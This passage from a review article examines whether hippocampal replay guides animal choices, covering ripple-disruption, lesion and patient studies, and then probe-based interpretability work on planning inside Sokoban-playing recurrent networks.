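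The cells that joined during the added part of a ripple tended to have place fields on the side arms, usually on the same arm as the cells that had fired before the light took effect. The light seems to have extended the replay of a path that had already begun. This is what we would expect if a rat benefits from replaying its options further ahead. But the researchers did not choose which arm the ripple represented, and they did not report whether a longer replay of the left arm sent the rat left. The replayed arm could also have been the one the rat had just visited, and a reminder of that arm would help it alternate.

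*Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* describes three experiments at KU Leuven in Belgium, with five rats in each. The rats had learned the rules before the disruption started, but they had to remember new locations on every trial or every day. Each experiment compared disruption with delayed pulses and with no pulses:

| What the rat had to do | Measure | Ripples disrupted | Delayed pulses | No pulses |
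|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit four arms of eight, then only the other four | Trials without an error | 68% | 73% | 72% |
| Learn which four arms of eight held food that day | Arm visits per trial late in the session (four is perfect) | 4.42 | 4.32 | 4.43 |
| Learn that day's order for visiting four arms | Correct visits late in the session | 85% | 87% | 85% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the rats did not run more slowly or hesitate more when their ripples were disrupted. If a rat needed replay to select its next arm, it should have made more mistakes. A small effect is still possible. The first experiment had about 150 trials with disruption and twice as many without, so by a rough calculation, disruption could have lowered the success rate by up to about 14 percentage points.

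### Why do the results conflict?

Jadhav and colleagues' experiment and the Leuven experiments used similar stimulation, but its timing may have differed. Jadhav and colleagues ended ripples within 25 ms of their onset. In Leuven, detection alone took a median of 37 ms, about a third of the length of a long ripple and more than half that of a shorter one. At the average speed that Wu and Wei measured for awake replay, 4.7 metres a second, a replay that started at the food would cover about 17 cm in that time and still be in the same 90 cm arm. Few complete routes can therefore have survived, though a replay that jumped straight to the next arm might have.

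The Leuven experiments also lacked a task in which disrupting awake ripples impaired performance. The researchers point out that when they had previously used the same equipment to interrupt ripples after learning, rats' memory for highly rewarded places weakened. Their method can evidently affect memory, though perhaps not within the time it takes to make a choice.

Some replay may escape this kind of disruption. Widloski and Foster (2025), in *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task*, found replays with no ripple, and whether a replay came with a ripple depended on the place it represented. The Leuven rats may therefore have kept some replay, which weakens the case that they chose without it. This possibility doesn't weaken Jadhav and colleagues' result, because their rats got worse even if some replay survived.

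The amount of memory the tasks require doesn't explain the conflict. A rat has to remember one arm on an outbound run, but had to remember four in the first Leuven task. The third Leuven task also tested memory for order, which alternation involves.

The rats' level of training is a better explanation, since Jadhav and colleagues' rats were learning a new task while the Leuven rats were experienced. The Leuven paper proposes that the effects of awake ripples build up over hours or days, for instance by helping a rat learn the maze's rules or turn them into a habit. It also cites Igata and colleagues as finding that rats learned more slowly when their ripples were disrupted. Singer and colleagues' recordings also fit this explanation, because the link between paired firing and correct choices largely disappeared once the rats had mastered the task.

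But training does not easily explain why Jadhav and colleagues' three control rats got worse when disruption began on the ninth day. Similarly, when Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues cut ripples short in five rats after the main experiment and a week's rest, outbound choices again got worse. Perhaps these rats needed more practice before they could manage without ripples, or perhaps alternation depends on ripples in a way that the Leuven tasks don't.

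Disrupting ripples on randomly chosen trials of the alternation task, both early and late in training, would help settle this. The Leuven researchers had a good opportunity to include such a test because the rats in their third experiment had already learned an alternation task.

### What might guide a choice without ripples?

If a trained rat can choose correctly without ripples, other activity must guide it. den Bakker and Kloosterman (2025), in *Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex are involved in spatial tuning*, recorded from the prefrontal cortex as rats learned a series of rules, such as going to the north arm or to whichever arm was lit. Prefrontal activity predicted the rat's next choice, but about 81% of the cells did not respond to ripples, and whether cells responded did not seem to be the main factor in the prediction.

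This was a recording study, so it cannot show what the rats would have done without ripples. Earlier ripples might have shaped the prefrontal activity, and a rat heading for a light has little need to replay a route. The journal's reviewers also judged the evidence incomplete, particularly for the claim that one group of prefrontal cells represents remote places during ripples and a separate group does so at other times.

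Theta sequences are another possibility, which the Leuven paper also raises. Joshi and colleagues disrupted them by stimulating the medial septum, an area that helps control the theta rhythm. While a rat ran, pulses of light activated cells there during the rising part of each theta cycle. This left place fields intact but disrupted the order in which place cells fired within the cycle.

Four rats with this disruption failed to learn outbound runs on a new W-shaped track. They returned to the arm they had just visited at about the chance rate, whereas control rats learned to avoid it. Inbound learning was not significantly worse. Replay during pauses on the track continued at about the usual rate, length and speed, so normal-looking replay was not enough for the rats to learn the outbound rule.

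However, the experiment does not show that the rats failed because they could not look ahead. Near the fork, the decoded position still reached as far ahead of them as in control rats, though its movement was much less rhythmic. The rats may have had trouble storing or retrieving a memory of their last run, and one of the paper's reviewers suggested a working-memory problem. The light may also have disturbed timing in areas outside the hippocampus that the medial septum connects to.

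Turning the light off for the middle third of each session did not restore the theta sequences. The researchers suggest that disruption during the first experience of a place has lasting effects on learning. The same reviewer pointed out that the theta rhythm had not fully recovered either, so the effects of the stimulation may not have worn off.

Disrupting theta sequences, like disrupting ripples in Jadhav and colleagues' study, impaired outbound runs and largely spared inbound ones. This similarity makes both results harder to interpret, because outbound runs are the more difficult part of the task and may suffer first from many kinds of disturbance. An outbound impairment is therefore weak evidence that the rat has lost a plan.

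### Activating a chosen place

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*, directly controlled which place the hippocampus represented. Mice ran along a two-metre virtual track and earned sugar water by stopping and licking in a reward zone. The researchers first mapped where each cell fired. Then, when a mouse reached the middle of the track, they used lasers to activate cells with place fields in the reward zone. An average of about 14 targeted place cells responded per session.

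When the researchers activated cells with place fields in the reward zone, the mice licked more in the middle of the track, where there was no reward. When they instead activated cells with fields near the start, the mice ran past the reward zone more often than in sessions with reward-zone activation. Activating a larger number of cells without place fields did not increase licking, so the effect depended on which cells fired.

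Activating place cells with lasers made the mice act as if they had already reached the reward zone. This is good evidence that place cells influence behaviour, but if the mice had treated the activity as a thought about a place further ahead, they should have kept running towards it. For replay to work as a plan, the brain has to distinguish a place the animal is considering from the place where it is. The lasers also activated the cells in clusters over a full second, without tracing a path.

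Robinson and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that did change where animals went. The experimenters stimulated a reward pathway each time a chosen place cell fired during sleep. After waking, the animals were more likely to visit that cell's place field. This looks more like background planning than a decision, because the stimulation attached value to a place well before the animal had to choose.

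### Training rats to produce the activity

Rats can also learn to control the activity themselves. In *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain-machine interface* (Lai, Tanaka and colleagues, 2023), rats first ran on a treadmill to visible goals in a virtual arena. The researchers then disconnected the treadmill and moved each rat to whatever virtual location they decoded from its hippocampal activity. In a second task, the rat stayed in the centre of the arena while the researchers moved an object to the decoded location, and the rat earned rewards while the object touched the goal.

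Three of the four rats managed both tasks. In the first, they took about 15 seconds to reach a goal, compared with 7 seconds by running, and on some trials they reached it while sitting still. In the second, they could hold the object near a distant goal for several seconds.

So rats can represent a place away from themselves when they have a reason to, which makes it more plausible that they sometimes think about a goal before setting off. But the activity lasted for seconds and did not depend on the population bursts in which replay normally occurs. The activity itself earned the reward, so the experiment could not test whether it influences a later choice. The goal was also visible, so the rats did not have to remember it.

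In *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay rate in rats*, Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues instead rewarded rats for producing large ripples. They used the eight-arm task with a moving goal from their 2021 study. At one central port, a rat had to produce a large enough ripple before it received food and could choose an arm. At the other, it only had to wait a similar length of time.

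Before the reward, ripples were about twice as frequent at the first port as at the second. After the reward they were slightly less frequent, and over the whole stay at the port their rate did not differ reliably from that of rats without this training. The ripples contained replays of a similar range of places to those in the earlier study. The training did not significantly affect memory performance.

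If rats choose an arm by replaying their options, we might expect more replay before the choice to help. It did not clearly help, which is mild evidence against that idea. But the rats partly compensated afterwards, and they may already have replayed as much as this simple maze required.

In *Closed-loop modulation of remote hippocampal representations with neurofeedback*, experimenters rewarded rats when their hippocampal activity represented a chosen location away from the animal. The rats learned to do this without a cue, and they could switch when the experimenters changed the target. The activity usually jumped to the target without tracing a route. According to PsyPost's *Scientists unlock the hidden workings of memory using neurofeedback in rats*, the researchers had expected these events to occur during ripples, but they did not. Loren Frank, who worked on the study, concluded that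 these rats did not deliberately retrieve memories during ripples. If so, evidence that rats can deliberately think of a place does not show that their replay is deliberate.

### Changing one path and watching the choice

None of these experiments added or removed a replayed path to one destination and then tested whether the animal went there. Fernández-Ruiz and colleagues came closest to manipulating paths. They extended natural sequences and choices improved, but they did not control which destination the sequences led to. Robinson and colleagues came closest to inducing specific content and observing the resulting behaviour, but they induced activity representing a single place rather than a path.

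An experiment could disrupt only the replays that lead to one arm. On randomly chosen trials, a computer would decode replays as they unfolded and interrupt those that turned left. On the other trials, it would interrupt the same number of replays that turned right. The rat would lose the same amount of replay on both kinds of trial, so a general disturbance could not explain a difference in its choices.

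The computer would have to identify the path quickly. If this took 40 ms, a replay at the speed Wu and Wei measured would already have covered about 19 cm. The rat should therefore wait close to the fork, so that the left and right paths separate early in the replay and most of the chosen arm has yet to be replayed when the pulse arrives.

The effect of disrupting replay should depend on what replay does. If replaying a path to an arm draws the rat towards it, interrupting replays of the left arm should make the rat go left less often, whether or not the arm holds a reward. If the rat uses replay to judge its options, the effect should depend on the reward. Interrupting replays of a good arm should make the rat less likely to choose it, while interrupting replays of a bad arm should make the rat more likely to choose it by mistake. If replay only maintains memories or trains other brain areas,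 the next choice should stay the same, but later choices might get worse. To distinguish these possibilities, experimenters would need to test rats both during learning and after long practice, and test them again later without disruption.

Inducing replay of a complete path would be a stronger test. Robinson and colleagues activated each group of cells for 100 ms, about as long as an entire replay. To imitate a replay through ten positions, experimenters would have to use lasers to activate ten groups in order, for about 10 ms each, while the animal sat still. As a control, they would activate the same groups in a scrambled order. The maze should have two equally good routes to the same food, so that the experimenters could distinguish an effect on the animal's choice of route from an effect on its interest in the goal.

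The experimenters could also induce the sequence for a path to an arm where the animal has learned to expect less food. If the animal then goes to that arm more often than after the scrambled sequence, the induced sequence acts as a prompt to follow the path. If it goes there less often, it has probably used the sequence to judge what it would find at the end of the path.

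## Can animals and people pursue goals with a damaged hippocampus?

Cutting a ripple short removes about a tenth of a second of hippocampal activity. Damaging or silencing the hippocampus removes much more, including replay, theta sequences and place cells. If an animal can still pursue a goal without a working hippocampus, it does not need hippocampal replay to have a goal. If it can't, the result is harder to interpret, because the animal may have lost its map of the place and not just the ability to plan with it.

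### Two tests of a goal

A rat that presses a lever for food may be trying to get the food, or it may just be pressing out of habit. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes two tests psychologists use to tell these apart. In a devaluation test, a rat first learns that one action produces pellets and another produces sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it eat pellets until it has had enough and offers it both actions. A rat that acts to get a particular food will now prefer the action that produces sugar solution.

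Neither action produces food during the test. Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor explain in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus-maze* why this is essential. If the rat received unwanted pellets after each press, it could gradually stop pressing without ever having expected pellets. When no food arrives, the rat can only combine what it already knows about each action with what it now wants.

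In a contingency test, the experimenter delivers food pellets whether or not the rat presses the lever. The food keeps its value, but pressing no longer affects whether the rat gets it, so a rat that keeps track of what its actions cause will press less.

Corbit and Balleine (2000), in *The role of the hippocampus in instrumental conditioning*, gave both tests to rats with damage to the dorsal hippocampus, the part from which most recordings of replay come. The rats learned to press two levers for two different foods as readily as intact rats. After eating their fill of one food, they pressed its lever less than the other, so they passed the devaluation test. But they failed the contingency test, because they did not reduce their pressing of a lever when it no longer affected whether they got food.

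That failure may have little to do with cells in the dorsal hippocampus. Corbit and Balleine made the lesions with electric current, which destroys nerve fibres passing through an area as well as the cells in it. In 2002, Corbit, Ostlund and Balleine traced sensitivity to contingency to the entorhinal cortex and the output fibres it sends through the dorsal hippocampus. Piquet, Faugère and Parkes, in *A hippocampo-cortical pathway detects changes in the validity of an action*, found that temporarily silencing the ventral hippocampus impaired performance on this test, while silencing the dorsal hippocampus did not. They think the impaired rats had trouble learning about the box. When pellets arrive for free, a rat has to learn that just being in the box predicts pellets, and these rats learned this poorly.

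### A temporary role in lever pressing

Corbit and Balleine's devaluation result seemed to conflict with recordings and brain scans that linked the hippocampus to goal-directed choice. Bradfield, Leung and colleagues, in *Goal-directed actions transiently depend on dorsal hippocampus*, noticed that the lesion studies had trained rats for days on rules that never changed. They repeated the devaluation test after much less training, silencing the dorsal hippocampus temporarily instead of destroying it. In separate experiments, they left the brain alone and moved the rats to a different but familiar box for the test. The two changes had the same effect:

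| Training and timing of the test | Dorsal hippocampus silenced | Tested in a different box |
|---|---|---|
| One or two days with the two foods, tested the next day | No preference for the food still wanted | No preference |
| Several more days of training | Normal preference | Normal preference |
| One or two days of training, tested a week later | Normal preference | Normal preference |

In one experiment, rats lost the preference when researchers silenced cells in CA1, the part of the hippocampus where place cells are most often recorded. Silencing the neighbouring area CA2 did not remove it. Only six rats had CA1 silenced, but the main effect of silencing also appeared in three other experiments.

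Bradfield and colleagues suggest that a rat at first remembers the levers as part of a particular episode in a particular box, and later just knows what each lever gives. They leave open whether silencing the hippocampus impairs the memory or the decision. Some rats whose hippocampus was silenced with a drug only during training failed the test the next day, even though the hippocampus was working again by then. These rats should have passed if the hippocampus only compared options at the moment of choice. Other rats failed when they received the drug only before the test, so rats seem to need the hippocampus both to form the memory and to use it soon afterwards.

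Other brain areas seem to have a permanent role in goal-directed action. According to *Goal-Directed Action Is Initially Impaired in a hAPP-J20 Mouse Model*, damage to parts of the striatum, prefrontal cortex, amygdala or thalamus can impair devaluation performance even after many days of training. Dorsal CA1 is the only area the paper's researchers know of that rats need at first but not later.

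These experiments show that a rat can choose an action to get an outcome it currently wants without a working dorsal hippocampus. Having a goal therefore does not require dorsal hippocampal replay, though an intact rat may still use replay to pursue one. The experiments also don't show that a rat could find its way through a maze without a working dorsal hippocampus, because they used two levers in a small box and the rat didn't have to work out a route.

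### Reaching food out of habit

A rat can also reach food in a maze without acting for the sake of the food. Kosaki and colleagues trained 12 rats with hippocampal lesions and 10 intact rats on a T-maze with chocolate pellets in one arm. The rats always started from the same place, so they could solve the task by learning either where the food was or which way to turn. Lesioned rats learned the task in an average of 29 trials and intact rats in 32, and the lesioned rats' runs showed no sign of impairment.

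The experimenters then started each rat from the opposite side of the maze, where the trained turn led away from the usual food arm. Intact rats tended to go to where the food had been. Most lesioned rats made the trained turn, even when they had been fed chocolate until they were full. By the standard of the devaluation test, they were acting out of habit.

But the intact rats did not clearly pass this devaluation test either. After eating chocolate, they still mostly went to the chocolate arm, though more slowly. The difference in slowing between the intact and lesioned rats fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). There is stronger evidence that the lesioned rats repeated a turn when they could have gone to a place. Kosaki and colleagues do not think the lesioned rats could no longer judge what food was worth, because rats with similar damage pass devaluation tests that use levers.

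In *Hippocampal lesions prevent adjustment to reward devaluation*, experimenters reduced the food at one of two sites in a figure-eight maze. Six control rats then changed their site preference, but seven rats with hippocampal lesions did not. The lesioned rats could discover the smaller reward by visiting the site, so they did not need to look ahead to adjust. Their failure suggests an inflexible habit, rather than specifically a failure to plan.

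### Familiar and unfamiliar starts in the water maze

The best-known evidence that rats need the hippocampus to find places comes from the water maze, a pool with a platform hidden just under the surface. The rat can't see or smell the platform, so it has to work out the location from features of the surrounding room. Morris and colleagues (1982) found that rats with hippocampal lesions were badly impaired at this. The same rats could still reach a platform they could see, so they were able to swim and wanted to get out of the water. *Interactions of spatial strategies producing generalization gradient and blocking* reproduces the impairment in a computer model.

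Rats with hippocampal damage can even do better than intact rats when a landmark marks the goal. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* describes an experiment in which the platform and a nearby landmark were moved together between sessions. On the first trial after a move, the rats with hippocampal damage found the platform faster, because intact rats tended to search where the platform had been before.

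In *Hippocampal representation in place learning*, Eichenbaum, Stewart and Morris (1990) studied rats with a related kind of damage, a cut to the fornix, which is a bundle of fibres that connects the hippocampus to areas deeper in the brain. These rats could also find a hidden platform if they always started from the same point. They learned almost as quickly as intact rats and, apart from an occasional near miss, usually escaped just as well. Tests showed that they used several distant features of the room rather than simply repeating a series of movements. But when the researchers changed the starting point or altered those features, the rats could not use what they had learned.

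A rat that can't find the platform from a new starting point might be unable to plan, but it might also not know where it is, or remember the platform only as it looks from one side. An open pool, like Pfeiffer and Foster's open arena, requires little route planning, so a faulty map is the more likely explanation.

Adding a barrier to the pool would help to separate loss of the map from loss of planning. A rat that swims straight to the platform from a new start but cannot get around a barrier has kept its map and lost something more like planning. Failure in the open pool would mean that the rat had lost the map.

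Other results suggest that hippocampal damage impairs the map. In *Forgetting, Reminding, and Remembering*, rats escaped onto a platform in an unfamiliar pool at the end of one test and then had a second test there. Intact rats searched in the right area the second time, but rats with complete hippocampal lesions showed no sign of having learned where the platform was. If they had not stored its location, they could not have planned a path to it, even if their ability to plan was intact.

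*Differential functions of the dorsal and intermediate regions of the hippocampus* reports a virtual-reality experiment that separates choosing a destination from getting there. Rats could travel to a zone with a better reward or one with a worse reward. When the dorsal hippocampus was silenced, they still headed for the better zone, but they aimed less precisely and took less direct paths. When the intermediate region was silenced, they aimed much worse and wandered somewhat aimlessly. The dorsal result fits the lever experiments, since the rats still pursued the outcome they preferred. Given the intermediate result, we shouldn't conclude from dorsal damage that no part of the hippocampus matters for choosing a goal.

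### Silencing the hippocampus in a planning task

In *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*, Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017) used a task in which rats had to take account of what their actions usually led to. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, a later paper from the same group, describes the steps. The rat pokes its nose into one of two choice ports, A or B. Choosing A makes a left-hand water port available 80% of the time and a right-hand one 20%, and choosing B does the reverse. The rat then pokes its nose into the available water port. At any given time, each water port gives water on either 80% or 20% of visits, and these reward odds reverse without warning.

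Suppose a rat chooses A, unexpectedly gets the right-hand port, and finds water there. If it repeats actions that led to water, it will choose A again, but if it uses its knowledge of the task, it will switch to B, which leads to the right-hand port 80% of the time. When the right-hand port gives water on 80% of visits and the left-hand port on 20%, choosing B yields water on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of trials, and choosing A on 32%.

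Rats normally chose as if they used this knowledge. According to *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, they did so less when researchers silenced either the dorsal hippocampus or the orbitofrontal cortex. Unlike the devaluation results, this impairment appeared in highly trained rats. This may be because the better water port kept changing, so the rats always had something new to learn.

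The rats' long training also makes the result harder to interpret. A rat could learn to follow a fixed rule. After getting water, it repeats its choice if that choice led to the usual port and switches if it didn't. After getting no water, it does the opposite. This rule produces choices that look planned, but the rat only needs to remember the last trial to follow it. Silencing the hippocampus might disrupt that memory.

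Even in a rat that plans, silencing could impair learning about the water ports rather than the choice between A and B. The title of the group's later paper indicates that they reached this conclusion about value signals in the orbitofrontal cortex. A similar explanation for the hippocampus would fit the view that replay updates stored knowledge for later use.

*Dorsal, but not ventral, hippocampal inactivation alters deliberation in rats* reports that silencing the dorsal hippocampus changed how rats paused and looked from side to side at a junction as they switched to a new rule. This suggests that the hippocampus affects how rats deliberate, though a rat that is unsure where it is might also look around differently.

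### Patients with part of the hippocampus removed

Vikbladh, Meager and colleagues (2019), in *Hippocampal Contributions to Model-Based Planning and Spatial Memory*, gave people a similar task with little training, so participants were less likely to be relying on a well-practised rule. They compared 19 healthy people with 19 patients whose epilepsy surgery had removed the front of one temporal lobe, including on average more than half of the hippocampus on that side. On each of 200 trials, participants chose between two spaceships, each of which usually flew to a different planet, and then picked an alien that might give a reward.

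The healthy people used a mixture of planning and repeating whichever choices had just been rewarded. The patients relied less on planning and more on repetition (p = 0.043 for the difference in balance). They earned about as much as the healthy people, because luck affects earnings far more than strategy does in this task. Among the patients, those who had lost more of the right hippocampus planned less, even after the researchers allowed for the total amount of tissue removed. The researchers found no such relationship for the left hippocampus.

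The same people also had to remember where objects belonged in a virtual arena. A landmark inside the arena sometimes moved, which showed whether a person had located an object by the landmark or by the arena's boundary. The patients were worse than healthy people at using the boundary but used the landmark normally, much like the lesioned rats in the pool. Healthy people who were better at using the boundary also planned more in the spaceship task, and this link was weaker in the patients.

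Vikbladh and colleagues conclude that planning and memory for places probably share a mechanism. The patients may therefore have planned less because they had a poorer map of the task, rather than because they had lost a separate ability to simulate the future. But the evidence for a shared mechanism is modest. In a fuller model of people's choices, the link between the two tasks no longer differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.081). The surgery also removed tissue outside the hippocampus, and years of epilepsy may have affected the rest of the brain.

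The task does not always detect planning. In *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, even healthy people showed no sign of planning on a version of it. A board game called Four-in-a-Row was more informative. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, played worse, overlooked relevant information and searched fewer moves ahead. Playing this game is closer to what most people mean by planning, and it would be useful to know how patients with hippocampal damage play it.

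### Finding the way around a familiar city

Maguire and colleagues (2006) studied TT, a former London taxi driver with damage to the hippocampus on both sides. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a brain inflammation had destroyed much of his hippocampal function, including his ability to imagine scenes. In a virtual version of London, he still recognised landmarks, knew how they were arranged and could drive to destinations along main roads, but he got lost when a route depended on smaller roads.

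TT could clearly hold a destination in mind and work towards it. His trouble with smaller roads might mean that he could no longer plan a complicated route, or that he had kept a coarse map of the city and lost the detail. The case of another patient, KC, makes the loss of detail more plausible. KC did about as well as healthy people on most tests of spatial memory, but he could not describe in detail the neighbourhood where he had lived for almost 40 years, a task that doesn't require choosing a route. However, he also had extensive damage elsewhere in the brain, including the prefrontal cortex.

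In unfamiliar places, people with hippocampal damage can struggle even to remember a location. Banta Lavenex, Colombo and colleagues (2014), in *The human hippocampus beyond the cognitive map*, asked a patient with damage to both hippocampi to find one, two or three pads among 23 on an open floor. The correct pads stayed the same over ten trials. The patient did worse than healthy people even with a single pad, a task that involves remembering a place but hardly any planning. Researchers still disagree about whether such patients have trouble only in new places or in familiar ones too, according to *Memory for novel and familiar environments relies on the hippocampus*.

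Detours should be a good test of route planning, because the traveller knows the destination but can't take the usual route. *Solving the detour problem in navigation* reviewed nine brain-imaging studies and found that none showed more hippocampal activity when people had to take a detour. This is some evidence against a special role for the hippocampus in working out new routes, although this kind of imaging is slow and could miss a few brief replays.

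The same review describes a patient with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex who often ended up at the wrong place in a familiar town, apparently because he could not keep his current destination in mind. TT, by contrast, knew where he was going but could not always find the way.

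## How are planned routes and targets read from artificial networks?

Rat researchers can record only a small fraction of the cells in a hippocampus, and when they interrupt a ripple they remove everything in it. In an artificial neural network, researchers can read every unit, change any of them by an exact amount, and rerun the same moment with and without the change. Several groups have used this access to look for plans inside trained networks and test whether those plans affect what the networks do.

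### Activations, probes and interventions

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a picture of a game board, into an output, such as a move, through layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights, which determine how strongly each unit affects the next and normally stay fixed afterwards. The activations are the values the units take while the network processes a particular input. They change from moment to moment, much as firing rates do in a brain.

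A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations. A linear probe calculates a score for each possible answer k:

score(k) = wₖ · g

Here g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of learned weights of the same length. The dot product multiplies their matching entries and adds the results. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Researchers keep probes simple so that a correct prediction reflects the network's computation rather than the probe's.

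A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the future, but this may have nothing to do with planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future outputs, though counting in twos takes no planning. The network may also not use the information a probe finds. Researchers therefore intervene by changing the activations so that the probe reads a different future, then check whether the network's behaviour changes to match.

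### A box-pushing game

Much of this work uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Pushing each box to the nearest target may block the way for the others and make the level impossible to solve.

Researchers usually study an agent called a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no world model or procedure for simulating moves. It learned to play from rewards alone. Even so, DRC agents rival agents with built-in search, and they solve more levels if researchers make them stand still for a few steps at the start. This behaviour suggests planning, though a large collection of learned rules of thumb might also produce it.

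The DRC has three layers, each laid out like the board, with 32 activations per square. For each move, the network makes three passes, called ticks, through all three layers. Activity carries over from one tick to the next, so the network can build on its earlier computation.

### Reading a route from the board

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for saying that a model-free agent plans. The agent must form plans, which they define as sequences of possible future actions, it must evaluate those plans by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence how it acts. The agent can make these predictions without a separate world model.

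The researchers trained probes to read two properties of each square on the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either property can also be "never". Because both concern the future, the researchers could label a square only after the agent had finished the level.

A probe for one square uses 32 activations to choose among five possible answers, so it has only 160 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. The correct answer for most squares is "never", because they get no further boxes or visits, so the researchers measured success with macro F1, which weights all five answers equally. If 80% of squares were "never", a probe that always output "never" would be right 80% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.18.

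Some of the future can be predicted from the board alone. For example, nothing will ever move onto a wall square. Bush and colleagues therefore trained baseline probes on the raw observation, and probes trained on the network's activations did far better. Each baseline probe received only one square or a block of nine, so this result shows that the network had combined information from elsewhere on the board. Widening the input from one square to nine helped the baseline probes a lot but barely helped the activation probes, which means that the network stores a square's future at that square.

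When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed paths from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at once. In some levels, an obvious but impossible route appeared first, and then a longer, workable one replaced it. In others, the agent changed which box would go to which target. These changes are the main evidence for the second condition, evaluation, but they are weaker than the other evidence because the network could change a route without having predicted where the old one would lead.

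The decoded plans also improved with time. The researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the probes predicted its later actions better as the ticks went by. They also tested versions of the agent saved during training. The better the probes could read a version's future actions, the more extra levels that version solved when given time to think. (Both could simply improve with training, so this correlation says less than the improvement within an episode.)

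For the intervention, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. To change this, they added a probe's own weights to the activations at chosen squares:

g′ = g + wₖ

They added the weights for "never" along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An attempt succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size:

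| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Same, random vectors | Box goes the long way | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors often worked too, and their success varied widely between sets, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the network near the short route. But the probe's weights worked much better in every layer. The researchers marked only the first step of the long route, and the agent had to work out the rest. The decoded plan also changed to run along the new route before the agent had walked it. These results are strong evidence for the third condition.

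*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, October 2026) offers a partial check on these findings. Du and Chung gave a team of AI research agents a network trained to play Sokoban and asked whether it formed plans, without showing them the 2025 paper. On average, the agents recovered 8.3 of the paper's 11 main findings. They did best at finding activations that predict future actions and worse at showing what those activations do, and they missed that plans grow from both ends. The agents' underlying models may have been trained on the paper, but other systems built on the same models recovered at most 19% of the findings, so recall of the paper alone probably doesn't explain the result.

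### From a plan to a search

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) also studied a DRC at about the same time and were less sure that it searched. Their paper, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguishes a plan (a sequence of future actions) from a search, which generates several full or partial plans, evaluates their outcomes and selects the best.

The evidence for a plan was good. A probe predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed the activations h by just enough to bring a probe's score up to a chosen level α:

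h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h · p) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the list of the probe's weights for the desired answer, and ‖p‖² is the sum of their squares. If the score is already at least α, nothing changes. On hard levels, this intervention made the agent push a box in a chosen new direction 49% of the time, or 82.5% if a push in any one of the three alternative directions counted as a success. Using the probe for the agent's own path had much less effect, with rates of 7% and 21% on the same two measures.

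Bush and colleagues had found the opposite, that the agent's path was easier to change than a box's. The difference probably comes from the levels they used, where the agent first had to walk to the part of the board with the boxes, so its own path mattered. In ordinary play, much of the agent's movement follows from the box it is pushing.

The 2024 study also found that the agent sometimes walked in circles before a push it could not undo. Its decoded plan changed 60% faster while it circled than at other times, so the agent seems to have learned to circle to gain time for computation.

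However, the researchers found no evidence of a search. No probe could read the value of a whole plan, and extra time helped on different levels from those where a standard search program had to examine the most positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not compare several plans and choose the best.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) revised their account of the same network after examining its activations and weights directly rather than relying on probes. The network's three layers have 96 channels in total, each a map with one activation per square. The researchers labelled 59 of them "path channels". In a path channel for "right", activity is high on the squares from which a box or the agent will later move right. When the researchers repeatedly erased what the 59 path channels had carried over from earlier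 steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

The plan grows through the network's kernels, small grids of weights that let activity on one square affect its neighbours. Suppose a box stands on square 2 of an empty row and the target is square 7. The network first marks "right" on squares 2 and 6, at the two ends of the path. A forward kernel copies the mark from square 2 to square 3, and a backward kernel copies it from square 6 to square 5. One more pass completes the path by filling in square 4. (The real network can add several squares in one tick.) Other kernels carry a path around a corner by passing activity from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. These kernels are weaker, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue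 straight.

Walls produce negative activity in the path channels, which stops paths from growing through them. The kernels that extend a path also carry this negative activity back along it, so a path that hits a dead end weakens from the blocked end. In one level, a path growing backwards from the target went straight on at a fork, turned at a wall and then hit another wall. The negative activity spread back towards the fork, and a path along the other branch replaced the first and reached the box. When the researchers forced the activity at the last wall to be positive, the path did not retreat, and the network produced a path through the wall.

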